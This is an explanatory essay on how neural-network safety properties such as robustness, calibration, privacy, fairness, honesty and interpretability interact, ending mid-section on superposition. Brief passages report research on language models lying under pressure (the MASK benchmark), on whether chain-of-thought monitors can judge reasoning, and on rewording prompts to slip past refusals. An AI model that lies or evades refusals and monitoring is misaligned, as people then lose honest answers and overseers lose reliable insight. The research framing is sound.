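# Do the safety properties of neural networks reinforce or undermine each other?

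## The six properties and what it means for them to help or hinder each other

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on a set of examples. The loss usually tracks accuracy and little else, but people who rely on a network also want it to keep working when someone tampers with the input (robustness), attach sensible confidence to its answers (calibration), avoid revealing its training data (privacy) and treat groups of people alike (fairness). They also want it to assert only what it represents as true (honesty), and they want to be able to find out why it acts as it does (interpretability).

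Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) complain in *Beyond Accuracy* that these properties have mostly been studied separately. As a result, for a long time few people knew how improving one affected the others. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, call it an "unintended interaction" when a defence against one risk makes a model more or less exposed to another. Much of the disagreement about these interactions comes from differences in what people measured.

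### Robustness and adversarial training

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and an attacker can compute such a change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned defence against this into an optimisation problem. They begin with a set S of changes that the attacker may make. For images, a common choice lets every pixel move by at most a small fixed amount. Adversarial training then looks for weights θ that solve

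min over θ of E[ max over Δ in S of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y its correct label, L the loss and E the average over the data.

The inner maximisation is the attack. In practice the trainer runs projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly works out how the loss changes with each pixel, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back if it has left the allowed set. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single step. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the altered image paired with the correct label.

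The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, scored 46% against their strongest attacks. The measure can overstate a network's robustness, because a better attack may find harmful changes that PGD missed.

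Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by accuracy on clean images. This makes strong and weak classifiers easier to compare, but the ratio can rise even when both accuracies fall. For example, if some treatment lowers a network's accuracy from 80% to 60% on clean images and from 40% to 36% under attack, its relative robustness rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

Robustness also covers changes not meant to do harm, such as blur, compression or a switch from photographs to sketches. For language models, the altered input is text, typically a prompt reworded to get past a refusal, and testers count how often the rewording works.

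### Calibration

If a network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised the usual measure of how far a network departs from this, the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and takes the weighted average of the gaps:

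ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have average confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other 40 have average confidence 0.6 and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

In this example the network is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, but the single figure shows neither. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out this weakness. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning also tends to understate the true error. Two studies that use different bins may therefore report different sizes for a side effect even if their models behave the same way.

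Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were badly overconfident, and that larger networks were more so. By 2021, however, some families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Developers can also correct much of the problem after training by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. This does not change the ranking of the answers. If a study measures calibration without temperature scaling, any damage it attributes to a method may therefore be easy to undo.

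### Privacy and DP-SGD

There are two measures of privacy, one based on attacks and the other on mathematics. The attack-based measure is membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) describes as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the adversary a record from the training set or a fresh one. The adversary can query the model and must guess which kind of record it was shown. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is low, because training lowers the loss on training examples.

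The adversary's average accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the low-loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time, worse than chance, on the 1% of records that looked most like members. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure the share of true members an attack finds while mislabeling very few non-members, say 0.1%, and by that measure the low-loss attack finds none.

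A failed attack proves little, since a cleverer one may succeed. Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means that one person's record can hardly change the probability of any result. The δ allows for a small probability that this guarantee fails, and should be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

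The standard way to train a network under such a guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced in its present form. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples (the directions in which each example would push the weights) and takes a step. DP-SGD changes the recipe as follows:

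1. Draw a random group of k examples and compute the gradient gᵢ of each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σC, and divide by k.
4. Move the weights against the result, and record how much of the privacy budget the step has used.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is (1/k) × (Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z). Clipping caps what any single record can contribute, and the noise hides what remains of that contribution. The procedure is the same a decade later in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about how to prove to outsiders that a developer followed it.

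The value of ε depends on how the privacy loss is calculated as well as on the training. For one setting (groups of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps), Abadi and colleagues' method gives ε ≈ 1.26, so one record changes the odds by a factor of at most about 3.5. The best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34 for the same run, which puts the limit at more than 11,000. ε is an upper bound on leakage and a successful attack gives a lower bound, but the actual leakage can be far from either.

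### Fairness

Most measures of group fairness compare a rate between groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses lending as its running example. Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. If a model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in one group and 70% in another, the gap in equal opportunity is 20 percentage points.

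These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a model that predicted every repayment perfectly would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also note that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalised odds. A finding that fairness fell is therefore incomplete until we know which gap widened.

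Studies of image classifiers often have no groups of people to compare. Some report the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across whatever groups the data allow. Hesse and colleagues use class balance, computed from the spread of accuracy and of average confidence across the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A classifier that recognises one category far better than another scores badly. Class balance may indicate how a method treats hard or rare cases, but a gap between object categories is not unfair to anyone, and Hesse and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real concerns about fairness.

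### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness and honesty are easy to confuse in language models. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, defines them separately. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. An honest system with correct beliefs is therefore truthful. A false answer can come from ignorance or dishonesty, and checking it against the facts doesn't show which.

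The best-known test of truthfulness is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as one about what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. *TruthfulQA* counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that answered "No comment" every time would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so *TruthfulQA* rates informativeness separately.

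Honesty is harder to test because someone has to establish what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model under pressure, for example by asking it to write publicity for a client whom the fact embarrasses, and count its statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Evasion does not count as a lie, so here too a model can score well by saying little.

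Distinguishing honesty from factual accuracy changes results. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with factual accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Anyone who used accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have wrongly concluded that models trained with more compute tended to be more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the reason to measure the two properties separately still applies.

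Honesty here includes being open about uncertainty. A model that sounds certain when its internal states indicate uncertainty is both dishonest and badly calibrated. Honesty and calibration therefore overlap by definition, which accounts for some of the "reinforcement" between them.

### Interpretability

Interpretability has no accepted measure, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists among the main problems of research on networks' internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that researchers often validate their methods by whether the result looks plausible. Hesse and colleagues left explainability out of their comparison of 326 image classifiers because any score would depend on the explanation method as much as on the classifier.

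The word also covers three different objects:

- **Internals** are the network's activations and the computations that connect them. Researchers look for a component that seems to stand for something, then alter it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.
- **Explanations** are accounts that a separate procedure produces for a given output. A typical one fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and reports which features mattered most. It identifies the inputs that count but not the computation that uses them.
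- **Written reasoning** is the text that a language model generates on the way to its answer, often called its chain of thought. It may or may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model analyse computer code for security flaws. When they suppressed an internal direction linked to identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning had some connection with the computation. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and even the reference solution, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it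 would have scored by always choosing the most common grade. In a second experiment, on answers that changed when the question cited an authority, the monitor did well, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A claim that a method "improves interpretability" can therefore be checked only if it specifies what has become more interpretable.

### Correlation, side effect and frontier

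"Robustness hurts calibration" can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

The claim that robustness hinders calibration can mean three things. The first is a correlation, where the more robust models in a varied collection tend to be worse calibrated. Testing this requires only measuring many models. The second is a side effect, where a method that raises robustness lowers calibration. Testing this requires comparing the same model with and without the method. The third is a frontier, where none of the best achievable models can gain robustness without losing calibration. Only a proof can settle this, though a long search that finds no better model is suggestive.

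Take four models with made-up scores out of 100, where higher is better on both counts.

| Model | Robustness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Small, before the robustness method | 20 | 60 |
| Small, after it | 40 | 50 |
| Large, before the robustness method | 50 | 80 |
| Large, after it | 70 | 70 |

Robustness training adds 20 points of robustness at both sizes and, as a side effect, lowers calibration by 10. But the correlation between the two properties across the four models is positive. The averages are 45 and 65, the products of the deviations from them sum to 400, and dividing by √(1300 × 500) ≈ 806 gives about +0.5. The correlation is positive because going from small to large adds 30 points of robustness and 20 of calibration, which outweighs the calibration lost to the method. Someone who saw only the scatter of points might conclude that the two properties support each other and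 that robustness training has no downside, while someone who saw only the two large models might conclude that the properties undermine each other.

Neither reading shows where the frontier lies. The large model before treatment beats both small ones on both scores, so a developer who starts with a small model has room to improve both scores at once. A developer has to choose between the two large models only because nobody in the example has built a model that scores (70, 80), though a different method might produce one.

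Unlike a correlation, a side effect also has a direction. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, Cresswell (2025) writes "A ⇀ B" to mean that a method for A harms B. He lists privacy ⇀ fairness and fairness ⇀ privacy separately, with a different mechanism for each. This is right, since private training may widen the gap between groups whether or not closing that gap exposes anyone's data. The arrow describes the effect of a method, so evidence that adversarial training harms another property is not enough to show that robustness itself causes the harm.

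One view is that the properties compete. Their demands conflict, so beyond some point better training can improve one property only by worsening another. Others hold that the properties reinforce each other, because a model that has learned the right things for the right reasons will tend to be more robust, easier to understand and better behaved. A third view is that the properties are mostly independent. On this view, when improving one property helps or harms another, the effect comes from the particular method used, and a better method could keep the benefit without the harm.

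## The view that the properties compete, and the proofs behind it

Cresswell makes the broadest case for competition by cataloguing conflicts between five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (a model's ability to report how unsure it is). For each of the ten pairs, he describes how each property harms the other. His main example of uncertainty quantification is the prediction set, a list of labels long enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A longer list means the model is less certain.

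| Pair | Harm in one direction | Harm in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, privacy | Fairness checks need sensitive data such as race or age | DP-SGD shrinks the large gradients that rare groups tend to produce |
| Fairness, robustness | Fairness methods can leave examples closer to the point where the decision flips | Adversarial training widens accuracy gaps between classes |
| Fairness, explainability | Rebalancing the data distorts which features look important | Explanations fit some groups better than others |
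| Fairness, uncertainty | Equal reliability across groups requires longer prediction sets | Prediction sets help people less with groups that get long ones |
| Privacy, robustness | DP-SGD can leave rougher decision boundaries | Adversarial training increases the influence of single records |
| Privacy, explainability | Noise in training makes explanations less accurate | Explanations help attackers identify training records |
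| Privacy, uncertainty | Clipping harms calibration | Prediction sets help attackers identify training records |
| Robustness, explainability | Outside images, adversarial training can make explanations less accurate | Attackers can change an explanation without changing the prediction |
| Robustness, uncertainty | Adversarial training lengthens prediction sets | Altered inputs break the guarantee behind prediction sets |
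| Explainability, uncertainty | Explanations vary with random noise, which users overlook | A set of answers is harder to explain than one answer |

In several rows, the harm comes from the same thing that makes the method work. DP-SGD caps each record's influence, which most reduces the influence of records that the model gets badly wrong, and these often come from rare groups. An explanation shows how a model treats an input, and because a model tends to treat its training inputs differently from others, the explanation can reveal whether an input was in the training data. Cresswell illustrates the danger with a fictional bank. Its fairness and robustness specialists approve a credit-card model, the privacy team then asks for it to be retrained with DP-SGD, and nobody repeats the fairness test. The retrained model rejects financially secure women.

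Still, Cresswell looked for harms and deliberately left out helpful interactions, so we can infer little about how the properties usually interact from his finding harm in all ten pairs. He mentions contrary evidence for two of the pairs. One group of researchers found that DP-SGD can improve robustness, and another found interventions that support fairness and robustness together. The last row of the table is also weaker than the rest. It is harder to explain why a model listed five labels than why it chose one, but the model itself is no harder to explain. Cresswell grants that some of these conflicts may be unavoidable but doesn't argue that all of them are, and he asks developers to set priorities among the properties before they start.

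Anyone who holds that the properties compete at the frontier therefore needs proofs, and a few exist. One shows that calibrated language models must sometimes hallucinate. The best known concerns calibration and fairness.

### Calibration and equal error rates

The COMPAS tool scores criminal defendants in the United States by their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

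Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such a clash is nearly unavoidable. They ask three things of a score that estimates the probability that a person has some property, such as carrying a disease:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group who receive a score of v, a fraction v have the property.
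- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who lack it also receive the same average score in both groups.

Let p be the share of a group that has the property (its base rate), y the average score of those who have it and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration forces the average score of the whole group to equal p, so

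(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the equation becomes x = 1 − y for one group and x = (1 − y)/4 for the other. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms, and it holds even for a scorer who knows the true probability for every combination of recorded facts.

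Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for yes-or-no decisions. It uses the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people without the property whom the model flags; the false negative rate (FNR), the share of people with the property whom it misses; and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the property. In any group,

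FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from arithmetic. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, a model with an FNR of 0.2 and a PPV of 0.8 flags 400 of the 500 people with the property. Those 400 must be 80% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the property, an FPR of 20%. In a second group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 20% and the same FNR and PPV, the model correctly flags 160 of 200 people and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, an FPR of 5%. People without the property are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, and no change to the model can alter that while the PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups.

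Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal across the two groups, the identity would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which raises the last factor in the identity.

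### How much of the conflict survives

The identity also gives the size of the conflict, which varies a great deal. If the base rates in the example were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 20% and about 16%. If the base rates stayed at 50% and 20% but the PPV rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the false positive rates would be about 4% and 1%, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 15. A more accurate model can therefore narrow the gap without a trade-off.

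Requiring only approximate fairness does little to remove the conflict if the tolerance is small. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if all three of their conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than √ε, or people with the property receive an average score of at least 1 − √ε(3√ε + 3/4). (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) For base rates of 50% and 20%, a tolerance of 1% still requires an average score of about 0.9, which few real predictors of human behaviour could reach. A tolerance of 5% lowers the requirement to about 0.68. At 10% the theorem sets no requirement, because √0.1 is about 0.32, which is more than the 0.30 difference between the base rates.

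The theorem requires scores that are calibrated within each group, so it doesn't apply to a study that reports only the usual expected calibration error, which pools everybody. Pooled calibration never conflicts with balance. If scores are distributed alike in both groups among people with the property, and alike among people without it, each score can be replaced with the share of people with that score, across both groups, who have the property. The new scores are calibrated overall and still balanced, although they are too low for the group with the higher base rate and too high for the other.

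Even calibration within groups is compatible with equal error rates, if the errors are counted on the final decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a set of yes-or-no decisions can come from calibrated scores with a single cut-off as long as, in each group, the PPV is at least the cut-off and the share of unflagged people who lack the property is more than one minus the cut-off. For example, a model might have an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, with base rates of 50% and 20% again. Flagged people then have the property 89% of the time in one group and 67% in the other, and unflagged people have it 18% and 5% of the time. If each person's score is the matching figure and the cut-off is 0.5, the scores are calibrated in each group and the decisions have equal error rates. The developer gives up equal PPV and equal average scores, so a "yes" is stronger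 evidence in one group than in the other. The proofs don't establish whether that is unfair, which is a moral question.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that a model calibrated within groups can also equalize one error measure across them, but equalizing two different ones requires perfect prediction. They measured errors by average scores. Their method makes the model worse for the better-served group by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration, and if nobody can improve the model for the worse-served group, no other calibrated model that equalizes the same measure makes fewer errors.

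Equalizing one error can greatly widen the gap in the other. Suppose that people without the property score 0.15 on average in the group with a 50% base rate and 0.05 in the group with a 20% base rate. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.20 would raise the average for its members without the property from 0.05 to 0.20, so to raise it to 0.15 the developer has to replace the individual scores of two thirds of the group with 0.20. By the calibration equation, the shortfall 1 − y for the group's members who have the property then rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The shortfall in the other group stays at 0.15, so the gap between the groups grows from 5 points to 45.

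Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. When they equalised false negatives between women and men in predictions of income, the gap in false positives grew. In predictions of heart disease, equalising a weighted sum of the two errors made the predictions only slightly worse, because the sums for the age groups were almost equal to begin with. The method failed on the COMPAS data because matching the false positive rates would have required a model worse than one that gives everyone the base rate. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) avoids the coin tosses by using a different amount of information for each group, but it too equalises only one kind of error. For the COMPAS case, Pleiss and colleagues prefer to improve the model for the worse-served group with more data or more useful features.

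### Exact fairness and pure privacy

Cummings and colleagues (2019) and Agarwal (2021) proved that no learning method can combine exact group fairness, pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and useful accuracy. To see why, suppose that a lender requires every model it trains to be fair on its training data.

1. Let h be a classifier that training on some dataset D can produce. Change one record in D. Pure privacy lets the probability of h fall by a factor of at most e^ε, so it stays above zero.
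2. Keep changing records until D has become some other dataset. After k changes, the probability of h is still at least e^(−kε) times what it was.
3. Since training on any dataset can produce h, and must never produce an unfair classifier, h has to be fair on every dataset.
4. If h approves some applicants and rejects others, there is always someone in one group whom it approves and someone in the other whom it rejects. Build a dataset in which every applicant who would repay resembles one of these two people, according to group. The gap in equal opportunity is then 100 percentage points.
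5. The only classifiers left are those that approve everybody or nobody.

The proof depends on requiring fairness with certainty, but it doesn't require exact equality. A lender who tolerated a gap of 5 or even 50 points would reach the same conclusion, because the dataset in step 4 has a gap of 100. Suppose instead that the lender accepts an unfair model once in a million runs, that ε = 1, and that training on D produces h at least half the time. Then h has to be fair only on datasets that differ from D in 13 records or fewer, because e^(−k)/2 is below one in a million when the number of changed records, k, is more than 13. If each group has thousands of applicants who would repay, 13 changed records barely affect the approval rates, but if a group has only 13 such applicants, the changes can replace them all and the conflict is as bad as before.

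The proof also depends on pure privacy (δ = 0). Developers normally use DP-SGD with δ above zero, so a result that is possible on one dataset can be impossible on its neighbour, and step 1 fails. The theorem therefore does not explain why DP-SGD often harms fairness in practice. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) list that harm among ten such interactions in *Implementing Responsible AI*, but add that specially constructed models can be approximately fair under differential privacy.

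### Privacy and accuracy on rare cases

Feldman's argument about memorisation, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), is closer to ordinary training. It starts from the observation that data have a long tail. A collection of bird photographs contains some species, poses and settings thousands of times and many others only once. Among the kinds of image that appear once, the learner cannot distinguish those that will appear again in testing from those so rare that they never will. It has to memorise the labels of both to get the first group right.

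Memorising has an exact meaning here. It is the probability that the trained model gives an example its recorded label, minus the same probability when that example is left out of training. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind of example, given that it has appeared exactly once. If there are 50,000 kinds whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples, then about 17% of the examples are one-offs and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a model that doesn't memorise them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible model, whose error rate is about 15%.

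Differential privacy directly limits this kind of memorisation. If ten labels are equally likely and nothing else in the data helps, a model that hasn't seen an example's label will guess it correctly 10% of the time. Under pure privacy, seeing the label can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the private model is right on at most 27% of one-off examples, while an ordinary network could get nearly all of them right. Feldman uses this to explain why limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for less frequent groups, because more of their members are one of a kind in the data. The conflict may extend further, since Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause the side effects that defences have on each other in general.

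But the limit loosens quickly. Above ε ≈ 2.3 it passes 100% and no longer restricts anything in this example. It also passes 100% at ε = 1 once there are three examples of a kind, because privacy then allows a factor of e³, or about 20. So people are at risk of worse predictions when the data includes few people similar to them. This is more likely for members of a minority, but a minority of 50,000 fairly similar people would not have this problem.

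The argument also assumes that the model cannot work out the label from everything else it has learned. A network that already recognises a rare bird from public photographs does not need to memorise the one private photograph of it. Better prior knowledge can therefore reduce the accuracy lost to privacy without weakening the guarantee, and Feldman expects better techniques to recover part of the lost accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets. The loss could also be larger than the bound suggests, because memorised rare examples can help a model deal with new combinations of what it has seen, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025).

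In early results that Feldman cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Predicting this difference from the theory would require estimating how many examples in each set are one of a kind, and how many of those a model could label correctly without training on them.

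## The view that they reinforce each other: robust image classifiers are easier to interpret

Robustness and interpretability have often improved together in image classifiers, and none of the proofs above concerns these two properties. Some of the evidence comes from saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a classifier's output. The simplest kind shows the input gradient, which is how fast the loss or the predicted category's score changes as each pixel changes. For an ordinary network, this map looks like static, with little trace of the object in the photograph.

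Attacks such as PGD follow the same gradient that a saliency map displays. If a network's output is sensitive to thousands of scattered background pixels, its saliency map will be hard to read, and an attacker will be able to change the output by altering many of those pixels slightly.

### Gradients that people can recognise

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this idea by penalising large gradients during training. Their networks minimise

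L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where L is the usual loss, ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ the strength of the penalty. On small images of digits and letters, the penalised networks resisted images that had been altered to fool other networks, and their gradients were easier to read as reasons for the prediction. Some attacks kept changing a digit until the penalised network misread it, and by then the digit often looked wrong to people too.

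The robustness in this experiment was limited. The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on those same networks, and many of the attacks were weak, single-step ones. Adversarial training provided stronger evidence. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers trace features of the object that people recognise, although the training does not reward this. They argue that, because the attack is restricted to changes people would ignore, a network that learns to ignore them too becomes more like human vision.

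Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) measure this resemblance in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. For an image x and a score with gradient g, they define the alignment as |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖, which is large when the gradient points in the same direction as the image. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of ⟨x, g⟩, the alignment equals the distance from x to the nearest image that gets the other label. For example, if a two-pixel image is x = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), a change of length 3 flips the label. If g = (0.6, 0.8), which is parallel to the image, flipping the label takes a change of length 5, and no other g requires a larger change. The most robust linear classifier for this image therefore has a saliency map that looks like the image.

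Real networks are not linear, so their robustness and alignment can differ. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with the gradient penalty at various strengths and attacked them with stronger methods, including PGD. On ImageNet, the median alignment still rose with the median robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A missing stroke may distinguish a 3 from an 8, but if the background is black, the pixels where it would be have the value zero and cannot raise the alignment.

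The basic finding has held up well. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same recognisable gradients under randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training classifiers to have recognisable gradients, and the classifiers became more robust. According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), however, the gradients are recognisable at intermediate levels of robustness, but pushing robustness too far makes them less recognisable and the classifiers less accurate.

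The broader claim that robust networks see as people do is less secure. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, notes that it rests mostly on looking at pictures of what the networks have learned. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three networks, with mixed results. On images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the robust networks went by shape, as people do, about 67% of the time, and the standard ones about 25%. But the robust GoogLeNet had twice as many colour detectors as the standard version and 20% fewer object detectors. Neurons in a robust AlexNet, an older network, each responded to 22 different concepts on average, compared with 26 in the standard version. A neuron that detects a plain colour is easier to describe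 than one that detects dogs, but describing it explains less about how the network recognises a dog. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 76% to 58% for the best of the three networks.

### Fragile features as a cause

Tsipras and colleagues use a toy problem to show how robustness and readable gradients could have a common cause. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, say 10,000. Each weak feature varies randomly around 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

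An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, on the side of the wrong label, and the ordinary classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the shift barely changes it. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to use the strong feature alone, and its accuracy is then 95% with or without the attack. In a linear classifier the input gradient is the list of weights, so the ordinary classifier's saliency map is spread faintly over 10,000 features, while the robust one's is a single bright spot. Relying on the strong feature alone makes the classifier both robust and readable, but lowers its accuracy on clean examples by 5 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this tradeoff in this problem, since any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean examples scores at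 most 19% under attack.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs are like this. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0, and robust if the correlation stays positive after the attacker's worst change to each image. Useful features that are not robust are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

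1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick a label at random, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. File the photograph under "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on this apparently mislabelled set and test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

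The new network classified the untouched photographs well. The slight changes must therefore contain patterns also found in real cat photographs, since nothing else in the training set connected the images with their labels.

In a second experiment, they rebuilt each training image to keep only the features an adversarially trained network uses. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same activations in that network as the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a fairly robust classifier. When they rebuilt the images with a standard network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

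If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the static in an ordinary network's saliency map is accurate, because the network relies on patterns that people can't see. Methods that clean up the map after training then hide some of what the network relies on, and a developer who wants an explanation that is both readable and correct has to train the network differently. Their account doesn't cover every attack, as they acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for altered images that exploit a blind spot in one network and no useful pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of the fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose.

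### Superposition as a cause

The other proposed cause lies in how a network stores its features. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can pack in many more by letting the directions overlap. This is superposition. If features have strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

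aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summed over every other feature i.

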